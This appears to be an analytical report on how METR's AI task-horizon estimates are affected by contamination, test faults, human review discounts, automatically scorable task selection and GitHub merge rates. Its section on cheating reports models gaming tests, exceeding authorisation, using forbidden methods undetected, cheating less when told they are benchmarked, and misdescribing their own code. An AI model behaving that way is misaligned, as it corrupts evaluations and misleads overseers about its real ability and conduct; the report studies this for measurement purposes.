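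Human review doesn't correct for contamination. If a model reproduces a patch it memorized from the project's history, maintainers would probably like the patch, because they have already merged it. Contamination can therefore raise both a model's test score and its human-review score. It can also hide the effect of unfair tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can use the function name that the tests require.

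### How cheating moves the horizon

Reward hacking has become a serious problem for METR's horizon estimates. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of it. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs for human review. Under METR's standard rule, a run with cheating counts as a failure.

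The choice of rule mattered enormously for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in mid-2026. In its evaluation that June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
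| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. The estimates differ so much partly because the suite has few long tasks. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure can be too harsh, since the agent might have completed the task without cheating. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. The standard rule puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

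For the earlier GPT-5.4, gentic.news gives second-hand time horizon figures of 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours when it counts as success. The second figure is about 2.3 times the first, a far smaller ratio than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Newer models don't necessarily cheat more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Exceeding authorisation is closely related to gaming a score, though not quite the same.

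How often a model cheats also depends on what it is told. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of a task can change the rate. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this on a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work. Reviewers can also miss cheating, which then stays in the data as success. In some runs Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own code, and peralice at first mistook correct reports of cheating for errors by the grader.

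### Effects on the trend and the review gap

Unfair tests would shift every model's horizon by about the same factor if they were spread evenly over short and long tasks. If 16% of tasks were impossible at every length and success on the rest followed a curve with a slope of 1, each model's measured 50% horizon would be about a third shorter than its true one. The doubling time would stay the same.

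Faults concentrated in long tasks would instead lower recent models' scores the most and make progress look too slow. A few faulty tasks can be enough to cause this. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that the best models were moving through in 2025. Benchmarks that don't measure horizons have a similar problem when scores get close to the maximum. Unfair tests make little difference to the score of a model that fails most problems anyway, but they can account for most of the remaining failures of a model that scores 80%.

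Contamination probably makes progress look too fast, at least on public benchmarks. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Older models had probably seen some of it too, and the exposure they share with newer models would raise all scores without changing the trend.

Reward hacking can make the horizon trend look too steep or too shallow, because its rate varies so much between models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon about doubles if cheating counts as failure and grows more than twentyfold if it counts as success. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which avoids the twentyfold result but may underrate models that cheat often. The rule also depends on detecting the cheating.

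Only the tests that wrongly reject code can offset the review gap. METR corrected its gap for the one issue in 27 with a wrong rejection, and the results hardly changed. A less favourable calculation uses OpenAI's figure of 16% of problems with faults. Suppose the models had written working fixes for all of these problems, the tests had rejected every one, and maintainers would have accepted them as often as other working patches (nearly six in ten, after adjustment). The success rate by human review would rise by about nine points, and the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15.

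## How does a lower pass rate change a horizon and a forecast date?

A review gap of 24 percentage points can greatly shorten a task horizon. In an appendix to the March 2026 study, METR converted the test results and the maintainers' decisions into task horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The horizon discount is the factor by which a horizon shrinks when human review or real use replaces tests. Its effect on a forecast depends mainly on whether it stays constant or grows as models improve.

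### Horizons on SWE-bench Verified

For each of the five models, METR fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

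The discounts here are calculated from the rounded minutes. METR gives Sonnet 4.5 a discount of roughly seven, presumably from unrounded figures. The geometric mean of the five discounts is about 6.4.

These horizons are less reliable than those from METR's own task suite. SWE-bench estimates task lengths in ranges, and METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, so every issue estimated at 15 minutes to an hour counts as 30 minutes. The issues also cover a narrow span of lengths, and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data to find the 50% points. GPT-5's two-minute horizon was therefore probably extrapolated from its results on longer issues.

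A figure in the appendix gives the average difference between the two kinds of horizon as "27.5 hrs", but the unit should be minutes. No horizon in the study is longer than 50 minutes, and the differences in the table average 27.4 minutes. With the unit corrected, the 95% interval runs from 20 to 262 minutes. Its upper end is five times the longest horizon in the table, which shows how unstable the extrapolation is.

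Horizons in minutes don't carry over to other benchmarks. When scored by tests, GPT-5's horizon is 39 minutes here and 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's main suite. A forecaster can at most carry over the ratio. METR considers the large drop in horizon length its most robust finding from this analysis and draws no firm conclusion about how fast horizons grow.

### Why a moderate loss of success costs so much horizon

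Suppose maintainers accept a fixed share q of the patches that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. If p(t) is an agent's chance of passing the tests on a task of length t, its chance of producing an acceptable patch is q · p(t). The 50% horizon under review is the length at which this product is one half:

q · p(t) = 0.5, so p(t) = 0.5/q

If maintainers reject three in eight of the passing patches (q = 0.625), the agent has to pass the tests 80% of the time to get half its attempts accepted. Its 50% horizon under review is therefore the same as its 80% horizon under tests. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so this rejection rate would have shortened those models' 50% horizons by the same factor.

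For other values of q, the answer depends on the slope of the success curve. The usual unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance is 0 logits and an 80% chance is about 1.4. The examples below use an illustrative slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, which means the odds of success fall by 45% with each doubling. Real slopes are similar or flatter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Combined with GPT-5's 50% horizon on the main suite, this implies a slope of 0.56. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply about 0.4.

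Putting p = 0.5/q into the formula for the horizon at any success rate gives:

horizon under review = h · (2q − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon under tests, and β is the slope per doubling divided by ln 2, or 0.87 for a slope of 0.6. With q = 0.75, the agent must pass the tests two times in three, or odds of 2 to 1. If its horizon under tests is 60 minutes, its odds of passing the tests on a 60-minute task are even, so they must double. That takes 1.16 halvings of the task length, which lowers the horizon to 27 minutes.

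| Share of passing patches accepted (q) | Test pass rate needed | Horizon under review, slope 0.6 | Horizon under review, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 46 min | 41 min |
| 75% | 67% | 27 min | 18 min |
| 60% | 83% | 9 min | 4 min |
| 55% | 91% | 4 min | 1 min |
| 50% | 100% | none | none |

All rows start from a 60-minute horizon under tests. If maintainers accept only half of the passing patches, the agent would have to pass the tests every time to reach 50% success, and the curve never quite reaches a 100% pass rate. Just above 50% acceptance, the horizon is extremely sensitive to the acceptance rate. A drop from 60% to 55% more than halves the horizon, yet for a model with 60 reviewed patches, that drop is a difference of only three patches. The maintainers reviewed between 30 and 63 passing patches per model, so the spread of discounts in METR's results, from 2 to 20, may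 largely be due to chance.

High-reliability horizons shrink more. If maintainers accept 90% of passing patches and the slope is 0.6, the 50% horizon shrinks by less than a quarter, but the 80% horizon shrinks by more than half. If they accept fewer than 80%, the agent has no 80% horizon.

The formula contains h only as a multiplier, so for a given q and slope the discount is the same at every horizon. With 60% acceptance, a 60-minute horizon becomes 9 minutes and a 16-hour horizon becomes two and a half hours. Some evidence supports using the same slope for every model. When METR tested different curves on held-out tasks, a single slope for all models predicted the results better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. But if newer models have flatter curves, as the fit for Opus 4.6 suggests, their discount will be larger even if maintainers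 are no stricter. At 60% acceptance, the discount divides the horizon by about 6 with a slope of 0.6 and by about 16 with a slope of 0.4.

The fixed share q is also an assumption, and it limits the success rate even on trivial tasks. Maintainers may instead reject few patches for very short tasks and many for long ones. One way to model this is to subtract the same number of logits at every task length. Suppose 50% of an agent's attempts at 60-minute tasks pass the tests, but maintainers accept only 30% of all attempts. The horizon is then 9 minutes with a fixed share and 23 minutes with a fixed loss in logits, because the second model lets success on short tasks recover towards 100%. An acceptance rate at one task length is therefore not enough to calculate the discount.

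### Does the discount include noise in the reviews?

METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the golden baseline of 68% in its main results, but it doesn't state in the appendix whether it did the same for the horizons. It describes fitting the curves to the maintainers' merge decisions, which suggests that it didn't adjust them, but it writes in the main text that it reports all scores relative to the baseline.

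With raw decisions, an agent whose patches were exactly as good as the human ones would have a q of 0.68. The formula above would then cut a 60-minute horizon to 18 minutes, a roughly threefold discount due to inconsistent reviewing alone. If METR used raw decisions, inconsistent reviewing could account for a good part of its sevenfold discount.

The average acceptance rates fit the adjusted reading better, though not decisively. Maintainers accepted about 58% of the test-passing patches after adjustment, for which the formula gives a discount of about eight. The rate before adjustment was about 40%, which is too low for the formula to give a horizon. METR's method would produce a horizon in either case, because a logistic curve always rises towards 100% on short enough tasks, even if the agent's actual success rate levels off well below that.

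### If difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes

The horizon can fall a lot when ability falls only a little. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, which is close to straight except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They estimate that a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

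Most of the drop on SWE-bench falls within this range. Four of the five models had horizons of 31 to 50 minutes when scored by tests, and all five had horizons of 2 to 8 minutes when scored by maintainers. A sevenfold drop is 2.8 doublings. With a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, this corresponds to a fall in success from 50% to 16% on a task of a given length. If the slope were only 0.1 in this range (again an illustrative number), success would fall from 50% to 43%.

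The loss of success in the March study was in between. Averaged over the five models, about 58% of attempts passed the tests, and maintainers accepted 33% after adjustment for the baseline, a difference of about one logit. With a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, that corresponds to 1.7 doublings, or about a threefold discount. This calculation is rough because it treats five different models as one and assumes the same loss in logits at every length. But it suggests that a forecaster who applies the sevenfold discount from SWE-bench to a horizon of many hours, where difficulty rises more steeply, may be discounting too much.

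This is tentative because the flat stretch is a finding about METR's tasks. SWE-bench has different tasks and only coarse estimates of their length, so its curve could have another shape. The slope for very long tasks, which forecasts of a one-month horizon depend on, is also unknown. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the current limit of about 30 hours, where difficulty could turn flat or steep again.

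They also suggest avoiding the conversion by plotting the models' estimated abilities directly. On METR's data, these abilities follow almost the same trend as the published horizons once both are on the same scale. Measuring the effect of human review as a loss of ability would avoid exaggerating it where the time scale is flat, though the result would no longer be in hours.

### A constant discount delays the date

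A discount D that is the same for every model lowers the trend line without changing its slope, just as a uniform error in the human times would. The resulting delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(D)

A sevenfold reduction in the horizon equals 2.8 doublings. This delays the forecast date by about 10 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports from METR's November 2026 update, or about 20 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper. The 3.6-month figure is less certain because most of the human times in the updated suite are estimates. For comparison, METR puts the usual error in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling.

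If growth stays exponential, the delay is the same for every target, so the forecast dates for a one-month horizon and a ten-year horizon both move 10 months later. If growth accelerates, the delay is shorter because the doublings that make up the difference come faster.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how a different kind of discount shortens a horizon. It calculates 80% horizons both for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a task picked at random from those of that length. Some random tasks are very hard, which lowers the success rate and makes the second horizon much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first horizon is 21 minutes and the second is 0.8 minutes.

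| Assumed growth | Delay to a one-month horizon | Delay to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20 months | 20 months |
| Power law | 14 months | 12 months |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | 11 months | 10 months |

Each delay is the difference between the average forecast dates for the two kinds of horizon. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR reported much longer 80% horizons from a similar analysis, so the size of this discount is in doubt. That doesn't change the overall pattern, which is that even a discount of more than twentyfold moves the date by less than two years at this pace, and by about half as much if growth accelerates.

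### A growing discount also slows the trend

The discount could instead grow with the horizon. A simple way to write this is to let the real horizon, meaning the one under review or in real use, rise as a power of the horizon under tests:

real horizon = c · (test horizon)^0.7

The exponent 0.7 is illustrative, and the constant c sets today's discount. Each doubling of the test horizon raises the discount by 23% and the real horizon by only 62%. The real horizon's doubling time is the test horizon's divided by 0.7, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 5.1 months, and one of seven months becomes ten.

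To compare the two cases, suppose that the best model has a test horizon of 16 hours and that the discount at that point is a factor of seven, which makes the real horizon about 2.3 hours. The target is a real horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. The starting value of 16 hours is the longest horizon that METR considered reliable on its older suite, and the latest estimates are higher.

| Assumption | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Test horizon when the real one reaches 160 hours |
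|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 12 months | 23 months | 160 hours |
| Constant sevenfold discount | 22 months | 43 months | 1,120 hours |
| Discount of seven today, growing as above | 32 months | 61 months | about 6,900 hours |

At the faster pace, the constant discount delays the forecast date by 10 months and the growing one by nearly 20. The growing discount rises from 7 to 43 by the time the real horizon reaches a working month, when the test horizon is more than three working years. Unlike the constant discount, it delays distant targets more than near ones. At the faster pace, each further tenfold increase in the target adds another five months to the delay.

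Unless the discount is constant, the result also depends on the horizon at which it was measured. METR measured the sevenfold discount for a model with a test horizon of 50 minutes. If the discount has grown by the same rule since, it is now 17 at a test horizon of 16 hours. The real horizon today would then be just under an hour, and reaching a real horizon of 160 hours would take 38 months at the faster pace.

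If the test horizon started at a 40-hour working week, with a discount of seven at that point, the wait at the faster pace would be about five months shorter in the first two cases and seven months shorter in the third. The constant discount would still cause a delay of 10 months.

Some forecasts use only the horizon's growth rate, which a constant discount doesn't change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, converts METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 into a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36. Dividing every horizon by seven leaves that rate unchanged, but an exponent of 0.7 would lower it to 1.35, below the range, and lengthen the doubling time to 187 days.

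## Are horizon tasks chosen because a machine can score them?

Every task in METR's 2025 suite had to come with a program that could score it. Having people regrade those tasks can't show how agents would do on work that no program can grade, because the suite excluded it. Horizon estimates may need a separate discount for that work, and the discount will grow if agents improve more slowly at it than at work a program can grade. METR's 2025 data showed agents doing worse on messier tasks but improving at about the same rate as on tidier ones. Its November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgment.

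### How METR put the suite together

The 97 tasks from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) belong to 46 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each task consists of instructions, some starting files, and a scoring function that returns a number between 0 and 1. According to Kwa and colleagues, the designers wanted realistic tasks that call for economically useful skills rather than the hardest possible problems, and expected people with a few years' experience to finish most of them. An agent can do every task by typing commands and editing text.

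The seven RE-Bench tasks are more open-ended, but each still produces a numerical score. In one, the agent is given a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) are in the wrong order, and it must restore as much of the model's performance as it can. The scoring program measures how well the repaired model predicts a standard collection of web text. To succeed, the agent must reach the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

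Another RE-Bench task is to turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a good chatbot. Because the quality of an answer is partly a matter of opinion, the scoring program uses another language model, Llama-3 8B, to compare the chatbot's answers with those of two reference models. The suite can therefore include work without a single right answer, as long as a machine can judge it. Automatic scoring can also miss rule violations. In one RE-Bench task, models sometimes used forbidden programming methods indirectly, in ways the scoring program couldn't detect, although Kwa and colleagues say this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

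METR wrote the short SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2, which fail at anything longer. In each one, the model must pick a file, decide which team should investigate an alert, pass a request to the right place, complete a word of code or do simple arithmetic. Colleagues in a real company might argue about which team should investigate an alert, but in the suite the question has one correct answer. METR wrote 71 tasks without first trying them on any model, then dropped those that more than one human tester had failed, which left 66.

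### Work that the suite leaves out

Kwa and colleagues describe several ways their tasks differ from real work. A scoring program limits the form a solution can take, which tends to make the task less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgments. None of the tasks involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake, partly because punishing tasks would have made the human timings more expensive. The agent's environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

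The tasks need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a large project. Context means knowledge that experienced employees have and most outside experts don't. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs in the same package and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Such a suite excludes work like choosing a research direction. A team leader might spend a week deciding which of several ideas to pursue. The decision depends on what colleagues know and want, the goal may shift during the week, and the team may not find out for a year whether the choice was good. A program could check that the leader had written a plan, but not whether the plan was good. The newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where it can be unclear what needs doing and people may disagree about whether work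 was done well. It predicts that these complications will matter more as agents take on tasks that last weeks or months.

### Why training could make the bias grow

AI developers now train models on the kind of problem that the suite can score. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt. Training then makes the steps the model took in successful attempts more likely. Both this method and automatically scored benchmarks require checks that are quick, cheap to run and hard to dispute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes automatically scorable tasks as "a domain where RL works best".

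According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. Developers find it harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction. The bias arises if training improves models faster on checkable work in general than on other work, even if they never saw METR's tasks in training.

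Suppose the horizon on checkable tasks doubles every four months and the horizon on other work doubles every eight months. After two years, the first has grown 64-fold and the second eightfold, so the ratio between them is eight times what it was at the start.

Training on checkable problems may also build skills that help with everything else, in which case both horizons would rise together. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and to improvements in reasoning, tool use, and adapting to mistakes. None of these is specific to tasks that a program can score. They examined 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, released a year later. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its failed runs, and o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison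 isn't quite even, because o1 solved more tasks and failed on harder ones. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

### Do agents improve more slowly on messier tasks?

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features of difficult real work that benchmarks tend to lack. These include limited resources, novel problems and environments that change while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. However, progress over time followed similar trends on the messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

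This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that models improve only on tidy tasks. If success is lower on messier work but rises just as steeply, a forecaster can apply a roughly constant discount. But the evidence is limited to the tasks in the suite. The paper lists automatic scoring and the absence of other agents among the ways its tasks differ from real work, and every task in the suite, even the messiest, has both features. Comparing messier with cleaner tasks therefore can't show how either feature affects the trend.

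The result is also limited because most of the models compared predate the training that could have made the two trends diverge. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems became a large part of training in late 2024, with reasoning models such as o1, and the paper's data end with o3 in April 2025.

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified as another check. Horizons there also grew exponentially, doubling around every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They think the benchmark's time estimates explain part of the difference. For the easiest issues, the estimates are lower than the time contractors need, which makes early models look weaker and the trend steeper. But SWE-bench Verified also includes only issues that a program could check, so finding the same kind of trend there is no evidence about work that this filter removes.

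The authors found little evidence of slower trends on the somewhat more realistic tasks they tried, but they don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work AI would have to do to automate software engineering jobs. They suggest that accurate forecasts may need more realistic benchmarks.

### Five issues from METR's own code

One trial in the 2025 paper did not use automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal METR repository, which the models could not have seen in training, and did not filter them by how easily solutions could be checked. They gave the issues to GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. The repository's maintainers then scored each solution as if reviewing a pull request. A solution got 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small quibbles,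 and 1 if they could merge it as it stood.

The table gives each model's average score over 5 to 12 runs. The authors split issue 9 in two because it described two unrelated pieces of work.

| Issue | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

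Issue 1 was a crash in a script that draws a chart. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and an outside contractor in 81, and both fixes could be merged unchanged. Issue 8 was a statistical flaw described in one sentence. The procedure for calculating error margins did not reweight the runs. A maintainer needed 20 minutes to fix it. A contractor spent 113 minutes, and the result still needed changes before it could be merged. Each agent scored zero in all five of its runs.

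The contractors were skilled but did not know the code. Issue 1 took the maintainer five minutes and the contractor well over an hour. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often got it wrong, which would be a poor result for a five-minute task but looks about normal for one that takes well over an hour.

Whether horizons are measured in contractor time or maintainer time matters for forecasts of when agents could replace a company's own engineers. If maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster, a two-hour horizon in contractor time is only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If that ratio stayed fixed and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon 8 to 15 months later in maintainer time than in contractor time. These estimates are rough because the 5 to 18 range comes from a handful of issues in one repository.

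The trial is weak evidence against a selection effect. Human reviewers graded work on unfiltered issues, and the agents did about as well as METR's curves predict for tasks that take contractors the same amount of time. But the trial covered only five issues and three models from 2024, so it could have missed a large difference. The issues were also still short, written requests to change code.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

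METR's 2025 suite consists mostly of software and research tasks, and the result depends heavily on that choice. METR warned in January 2026 that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. When its researchers applied the same method to other domains in 2025, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons on visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of up to about 6.6 doublings, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

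A program can often check whether an agent filled in a form correctly, just as it can check a proof or a piece of code, so ease of scoring doesn't explain this difference. The comparison shows that a horizon measured on one kind of work can be badly wrong for another even when a program can check both. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that missing tests explain every shortfall outside the suite.

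Time may not be a good guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of 1,400 freelance software jobs that paid over $1 million in total. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. If longer jobs are not harder for the model, its success curve has no clear slope and no meaningful point where it crosses 50%.

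### Judgment tasks in the November 2026 update

In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues state that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research "are getting harder to measure". The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks with checkable results.

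In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A good design has to measure something that matters, be hard to game, and give researchers new information. A program can check that the evaluation runs, but it can't judge whether the design meets these criteria.

The staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, while Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are compatible if the bar is lower than what METR would need for its own research, or if a borderline rating still leaves a design short of practical use. Neither source explains where METR set the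 bar. The safest reading is that the best models had improved a good deal in a year but had still not produced an evaluation that METR wanted.

A total of zero is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Reviewers reject some good human work, which is why METR used a golden baseline for code. They probably reject research proposals more often, since most ideas for a new evaluation never become one. To show how far behind the models are, METR's staff would have to review designs by experienced researchers under the same conditions and count how many they found useful.

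In another judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR may have used the same material in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which included a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation among its five tasks (METR, 2026). That dataset comes from a paper on rated conceptual arguments. If people have already rated the arguments, a program can check the model's ratings against theirs, even though the task depends on judgment. Developers could also train models on such ratings. This would weaken the link between checkable work and tidy work, but the approach is expensive, and the model would learn to agree with the raters, who may be wrong.

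Another task in the September evaluation was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition in AI research and development. A speedrun is easy to score because it is timed. Research needs both the ability to decide which experiments are worth running and the ability to then make them run faster.

METR does not treat the judgment results as a second trend line. There are few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that hard-to-verify work is much harder to study than checkable work, and especially hard to quantify. He expects trends on it to remain difficult to establish. For example, the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't give a doubling time, because it consists of only two verbal ratings a year apart.

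Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

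## What do merge rates on public repositories show?

A merge rate is the share of pull requests that are merged. Published rates for agents on GitHub range from under 40% to over 90%. Unlike the hypothetical decisions in METR's studies, these merges put code into real projects, and there are millions of them. But forecasters can't use the rates to correct a benchmark score, because the rates depend heavily on how people use each agent, which projects they use it in and how researchers count.

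### The AIDev dataset

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset from Queen's University in Canada. Its creators searched GitHub for traces that agents leave, such as branch names beginning with "codex/". *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the first version, which contained 456,535 pull requests by five agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version, which has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and ends on August 1, 2025.

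Researchers mostly work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users and a rough measure of popularity. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), 71.5% of these ended in a merge, 21.6% closed without one, and 6.9% were still open. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, give merge rates by agent and type of change:

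| Agent | Pull requests | All types | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 81% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 74% | 60% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 75% | 57% | 57% | only 3 cases |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 71% | 54% | 43% | 35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 61% | 38% | 42% | 27% |

Codex opened nearly two thirds of the pull requests, so the overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex's rate. The unweighted average of the five agents' rates is 61%.

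Merge rates depend about as much on the type of change as on the agent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a 29-point difference between the merge rates for routine upkeep (84.0%) and performance work (55.4%), larger than the differences between agents within most types. Agents may be better at well-structured tasks, or reviewers may be less strict with documentation. Either way, an agent that people use mainly for documentation will have a higher merge rate than one they use for performance work.

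The subset is also out of date. Claude Code accounts for 1.4% of it, but Amplifying's online tracker, *Agent Trends*, shows that by October 31, 2026, 19.8% of new public pull requests were marked as Claude's. *Coding Agents* (Amplifying, 2026) gives merge rates from around June 2026: 91.5% for Claude Code, 87.1% for Codex, 80.5% for Copilot, 66.4% for Cursor and 61.3% for Devin. All five are higher than in AIDev. Better models may explain some of the difference, but some may also arise because AIDev's subset leaves out less popular repositories, where agents' merge rates tend to be higher.

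Trackers can also report very different merge rates for the same agent. Amplifying puts Google's Jules at 43.3%, while Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, which has followed public pull requests since May 2025, puts it at 93.0%. Logicstar excludes open pull requests, but including them would lower its figure only to 87%.

### Agents compared with people

Whether a 70% merge rate is good depends on how often people's pull requests are merged, and studies have used quite different sets of human pull requests for comparison. Li and colleagues sampled 6,628 from the popular repositories where the agents had worked. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 31,268 agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers made without it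 in the same projects. Logicstar counts all public pull requests, including 20.9 million by people.

| Source | Merge rate, agents | Merge rate, people | Open pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 38% (Copilot) to 65% (Codex) | 77% | included |
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | 77% | 83% | excluded |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 84% (Claude Code) | 91% | excluded |
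| Logicstar, same five agents as AIDev | 74% (Devin) to 93% (Codex) | 80% | excluded |

In the first three rows, people have higher merge rates than agents, but in Logicstar's much larger count, Codex is 13 points ahead of people. The sources differ slightly because they treat open pull requests differently. If Li and colleagues had excluded them, the merge rates would have been 75% for Codex, 54% for Copilot and 83% for people. The mix of repositories probably matters more. Logicstar notes that people use Codex mainly in repositories with ten stars or fewer, and that agents' merge rates drop significantly in more popular repositories, while human rates are more stable. In repositories with few stars, the person who asked for the change is often the one who merges it.

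Adjusting for differences between repositories can reverse the ranking of agents by merge rate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python repositories, up to November 2025. The raw merge rates were 90% for Codex and 76% for Claude Code. After adjustment, they were 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code.

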